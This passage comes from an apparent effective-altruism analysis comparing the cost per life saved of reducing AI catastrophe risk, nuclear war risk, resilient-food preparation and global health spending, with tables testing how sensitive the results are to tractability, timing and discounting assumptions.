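| Biological catastrophe | About $2.5 billion | 3% | 8 billion | About $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion | 40% | 5 billion | $1,250 |
| Global health | – | – | – | $4,500 |

The 10% risk for AI is Ord's estimate. 80,000 Hours had guessed several years earlier that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%, and Lifland assumed the spending would last thirty years, for a total of $3 billion. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths. Reducing that risk by 1%, from 10% to 9.9%, would prevent 8 million expected deaths, at $375 each.

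80,000 Hours put the chance of nuclear war over the next hundred years at 10–85%, and Lifland used 40%. He multiplied this by Rodriguez's death toll, rounded to 5 billion, to get 2 billion expected deaths. He knew of no estimate of how much spending reduces nuclear risk, so he used one from biosecurity. If $25 billion removes 1% of the risk, it saves 20 million people at $1,250 each.

On these inputs, nuclear war causes two and a half times as many expected deaths as AI. Saving a living person by reducing AI risk costs less only because Lifland assumed that removing 1% of AI risk costs about an eighth as much as removing 1% of nuclear risk.

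He warned that his estimates were rough and treated figures that differed by a factor of ten to a hundred as roughly equal, so the threefold gap between AI and nuclear war doesn't rank one above the other. His table also put existential risks in general at $125 to $1,250 per life, based on a proposal to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk. One reader objected that the price donors are willing to pay doesn't show that anyone can reduce the risk for that amount. The person who made the proposal replied that much of his thinking on the numbers "grew out of an afternoon".

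### What happens when one input changes

The nuclear calculation combines the chance of any nuclear war with the death toll of a full-scale one. Ord's 5% estimate for full-scale war fits that death toll better, and the AI figure is also his. Using the 5% estimate raises the cost to $10,000 per life saved, more than twice the cost of saving a life through global health work.

The tractability estimate, borrowed from biosecurity, is no more certain. Lifland started from a biosecurity paper which estimated that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the biological risk. For biosecurity, he divided that cost by 100, partly because the paper called its estimate conservative and partly because such work also prevents smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he divided it by only 10. Dividing by 100 in both cases would lower the cost of saving a life from nuclear war to $125, a third of the cost for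 AI.

The AI figure depends on an old guess. If removing 1% of the AI risk also cost $25 billion, saving a life would cost $3,125.

| Change to Lifland's inputs | AI | Nuclear war | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $375 | $1,250 | AI |
| Full-scale war has a 5% chance | $375 | $10,000 | AI |
| Nuclear risk is as tractable as he assumed for biosecurity | $375 | $125 | Nuclear war |
| AI risk is only as tractable as he assumed for nuclear war | $3,125 | $1,250 | Nuclear war |
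| Full-scale war has a 5% chance, and AI risk is only as tractable as he assumed for nuclear war | $3,125 | $10,000 | AI |

Correcting the mismatch in the nuclear figures increases AI's cost advantage, but changing either guess about tractability makes it cheaper to save a person by reducing nuclear risk. When both risks are equally tractable, as in the last row, saving a person costs less by reducing whichever risk has more expected deaths.

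Lifland also found it unclear whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. He assumed 1% of the risk; a reduction of one percentage point would make the cost per life saved from AI catastrophe ten times lower, at $37.50. The same ambiguity affects a forum commenter's claim that a Manhattan Project for AI safety, costing $26 billion, would save lives at $325 each even if it reduced existential risk by "a mere 1%". The $325 figure is right for a reduction of one percentage point, but if the project removed 1% of a 10% risk, the cost per life would be $3,250, not far below GiveWell's.

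### How much the next dollar can do

Luke Muehlhauser, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than 80,000 Hours had guessed, given the projects donors could fund. He concluded that AI safety might have to count the value of future people to be as cost-effective as bednets, though perhaps not to meet the standards governments use. On Lifland's figures, spending on AI safety is less cost-effective than spending on nuclear war if $3 billion removes less than 0.3% of AI risk, and less cost-effective than global health if it removes less than about 0.08%.

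Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, raised a different problem in a reply to Lifland. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, but he expected donors and governments to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. He thought each dollar added to that total would achieve 10 to 100 times less. He suggested that reducing the risk by a first percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives about twenty times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. The next point might cost more than $100 billion, which would remove most of that advantage.

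In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) assume logarithmic returns, which means the effect of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. If spending on a cause has grown tenfold, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. A tenfold increase in spending would therefore raise the cost in Lifland's AI estimate from $375 to $3,750.

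Their own estimate for AI safety starts with researchers, and their average inputs give the following result:

1. About 500 people will be working on AI safety when dangerous systems arrive. Doubling that number would prevent 3% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, or 0.006% per added researcher. The first one added is worth about 1.4 times the average, or 0.0084%.
2. A new researcher also attracts others, so that each one hired today eventually means 2.3 more in the field. That raises the effect to 0.019%.
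3. The chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly 5%. One extra researcher therefore lowers it by about ten in a million, which in a world of 9 billion people saves about 95,000 lives on average.
4. Employing that researcher for a whole career costs $6 million, or about $63 per life.

The last step leaves out the other researchers' pay, and including it would more than double the cost. The inputs are also very uncertain, and the published range is $16 to $12,000. If the field grew to 5,000 people and doubling it still prevented only 3% of catastrophes, the $63 would become $630. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* is more optimistic. It estimates that a typical researcher lowers the chance of catastrophe by 31 in a million. At the same career cost, that would save a life for about $23.

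An extra dollar can do less good against a larger risk if that risk already receives much more money. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues concluded that AI safety was more important than preparing for disasters that disable industry, and should get more money in total. But they were 50–88% confident that spending about $40 million on such preparation would do more good than spending it on AI safety. They were comparing effects on the long-term future, but existing spending reduces the value of an extra dollar in the same way when only living people count.

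The rule is hard to apply to nuclear war because philanthropists spend about $30 million a year on nuclear security, while governments spend billions. If private projects do work that governments neglect, such as unofficial talks between rivals, the smaller figure matters more. The loss of a foundation that supplied 45% of private funding would then make the next dollar about 1.8 times as effective. If private money mostly adds to what diplomats already do, the loss would hardly change the next dollar's effectiveness.

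Nobody has measured how much a given sum of money would reduce either risk. At $4,500 per life, GiveWell's charities could in principle save about 222,000 people with $1 billion. The next table shows how much of each risk the same sum would have to remove over twenty years to save as many people, using the low, middle and high estimates from earlier sections.

| Estimate of the risk | US–Russian nuclear war | AI takeover |
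|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 7% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| High | 0.1% | 0.02% |

In the middle row, nuclear work is the better choice only if $1 billion removes about three times as large a share of the nuclear risk as it would of the AI risk. This is plausible. Superforecasters in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues thought a secure crisis network between nuclear states would cut the risk of a catastrophic war by 15%. If the cut applied equally to full-scale war and lasted twenty years, a $1 billion campaign would need to raise the chance that governments build the network by 3.5 percentage points to match GiveWell's charities. A $30 million campaign would need to raise it by only 0.1 percentage points. Whether any campaign could do so depends on diplomacy, which the forecasts do not cover.

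### Years of life and the effect of ageing

All these figures count deaths, but Lewis's 2018 model counted years of life. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Subtracting 38 from 70.5 leaves 32.5 years per person, so sudden extinction would destroy 247 billion life-years. Lewis called this method naive, and its result is too low because people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. Using the survival rates from earlier, people alive today have about 46 years left on average, or 380 billion life-years in total.

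He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would remove about 1% of that risk. When he used a range for each uncertain input, each year of spending reduced the risk by an average of about 1.3 in a million, saving about 330,000 life-years. The cost per life-year ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

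Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The mean is probably higher because it averages the cost over all the simulated cases, including those in which the money achieves little and the cost is therefore enormous. For a donor who wants to save as many years as possible, $3,000 is the more useful figure.

Lewis thought the best global health projects were cheaper than reducing extinction risk. If a $4,500 donation saves a child who lives another sixty years, each year costs $75. But he thought reducing extinction risk compared well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. One reader had helped build a similar model that gave a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life. It assumed that the risk by 2050 was 7% and that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower it to 6%. The reader said the true cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher.

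The model covers extinction from any cause, so it doesn't rank AI against nuclear war. Replacing its 0.01% with each risk's yearly chance of killing an average person allows that comparison. At the middle estimates, that chance is about 0.025% for a US–Russian war and 0.075% for an AI takeover. If both risks are as easy to reduce as Lewis assumed, his $9,200 estimate falls to about $3,600 for nuclear war and $1,200 for AI.

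The date of a disaster affects years of life lost more than it affects deaths, because people alive today who are still living when a late disaster strikes will be old and have fewer years left. The table uses the survival rates from the earlier section on timelines, with linear interpolation between them.

| Everyone dies in | Share of people alive today who are still living | Years each survivor loses | Years lost per person alive today |
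|---|---|---|---|
| The present year | 100% | 46 | 46 |
| 10 years | 94% | 39 | 37 |
| 20 years | 87% | 32 | 28 |
| 50 years | 45% | 18 | 8 |
| 80 years | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

A disaster twenty years from now would kill 13% fewer of the people alive today than one now, and take about 40% fewer years of life from them. Preventing a disaster fifty years away would save less than half as many of them as preventing one now, and about a sixth as many years. Population ageing also matters when the count includes people not yet born. Lewis points out that falling birth rates make the average person older, so a later extinction would take fewer remaining years from each person alive at the time.

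Lifland counted all 8 billion people alive today as if they would live through the whole century, as several readers noticed. If both risks are spread evenly over a hundred years, on average only about 46% of today's people will still be alive when a catastrophe happens. The cost per life saved then rises from $375 to about $800 for AI and from $1,250 to about $2,700 for nuclear war. If the whole AI risk instead falls in the next twenty years, while the nuclear risk stays evenly spread, the cost for AI rises only to about $400, which roughly doubles AI's cost advantage over nuclear war.

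### What a government would pay

Governments accept much higher costs than donors to global health do. Shulman and Thornley assess a set of measures that the United States could take over ten years against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out what this is worth to Americans:

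1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of just under nine billion. A 0.1-point cut therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the spending all comes at the start and the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion.

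About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefit is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. These figures rest on deliberately cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut in risk is a better estimate. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

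The same $400 billion programme is less attractive to a donor. Worldwide, a 0.1-point cut in the risk of five billion deaths saves five million people, at $80,000 each. Even with a 0.5-point cut, the cost is $16,000 each, more than three times GiveWell's figure. Muehlhauser distinguishes between saving lives for less money than bednets do and meeting government standards. The programme can be a bargain for the US Treasury but a poor choice for someone who could give the money to a malaria charity.

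The calculation does not rank nuclear war against AI, because the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is for all the measures together. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, nearly all is for biosecurity, and nuclear measures and AI safety account for at most $10 billion each. Using the same cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0016 percentage points. On Ord's figures, that is about 0.3% of the decade's nuclear risk or 0.15% of its AI risk. Both reductions seem achievable for a government that can change its own missile policy or regulate its own AI companies, so it has good reason to pay for both.

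### Preparing for the famine

Most of the expected deaths from nuclear war come from hunger, so money can save people without making war any less likely. Denkenberger and colleagues compare the cost of saving people alive today by developing resilient foods with the cost for AI safety and global health:

| Cause | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, for 10% shortfalls in the world's harvest | $0.20–$400 |
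| AI safety | $16–$12,000 |
| Global health | $900–$7,000 |

The food figure comes from an earlier study and covers shortfalls of 3% to 30% caused by extreme weather, crop disease or a regional nuclear war. It leaves out the largest nuclear wars. Denkenberger works for ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods, though two of the paper's four authors have also published on AI safety.

The assumed death toll looks high for the milder shortfalls. The earlier study expected such a shortfall to kill 500 million people, mainly because the poor could not afford food once prices rose. Xia and colleagues' mildest scenario, a 7% loss, led to 255 million deaths without food trade but only 4 million with it. A toll of 4 million would raise the cost range to between $25 and $50,000 per life saved. A toll of 500 million is more plausible for a shortfall of 20% or more.

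The case for these foods is stronger for a full-scale nuclear war. At the middle rate, the chance of one over twenty years is 2%. By Denkenberger's guesses, planning and research would save about 540 million more people in a famine that would otherwise kill 2.1 billion. The paper's average estimate for the cost of that work is $80 million, or about $7 per life saved after accounting for the 2% chance of war. Even if the guesses are a hundred times too optimistic, the cost per life is about $740, well below GiveWell's. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research's estimate for a campaign on government food plans is between the two, at $170 per life.

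These low costs apply to small sums. The Centre's campaign would cost $1 million, and a second million could not be spent on the same plans. If the cost per life rises in proportion to total spending, as logarithmic returns imply, it would rise from $170 to GiveWell's $4,500 once spending reached about $26 million. Denkenberger and colleagues, however, think billions of dollars could be spent on resilient foods before global health became the better use of money.
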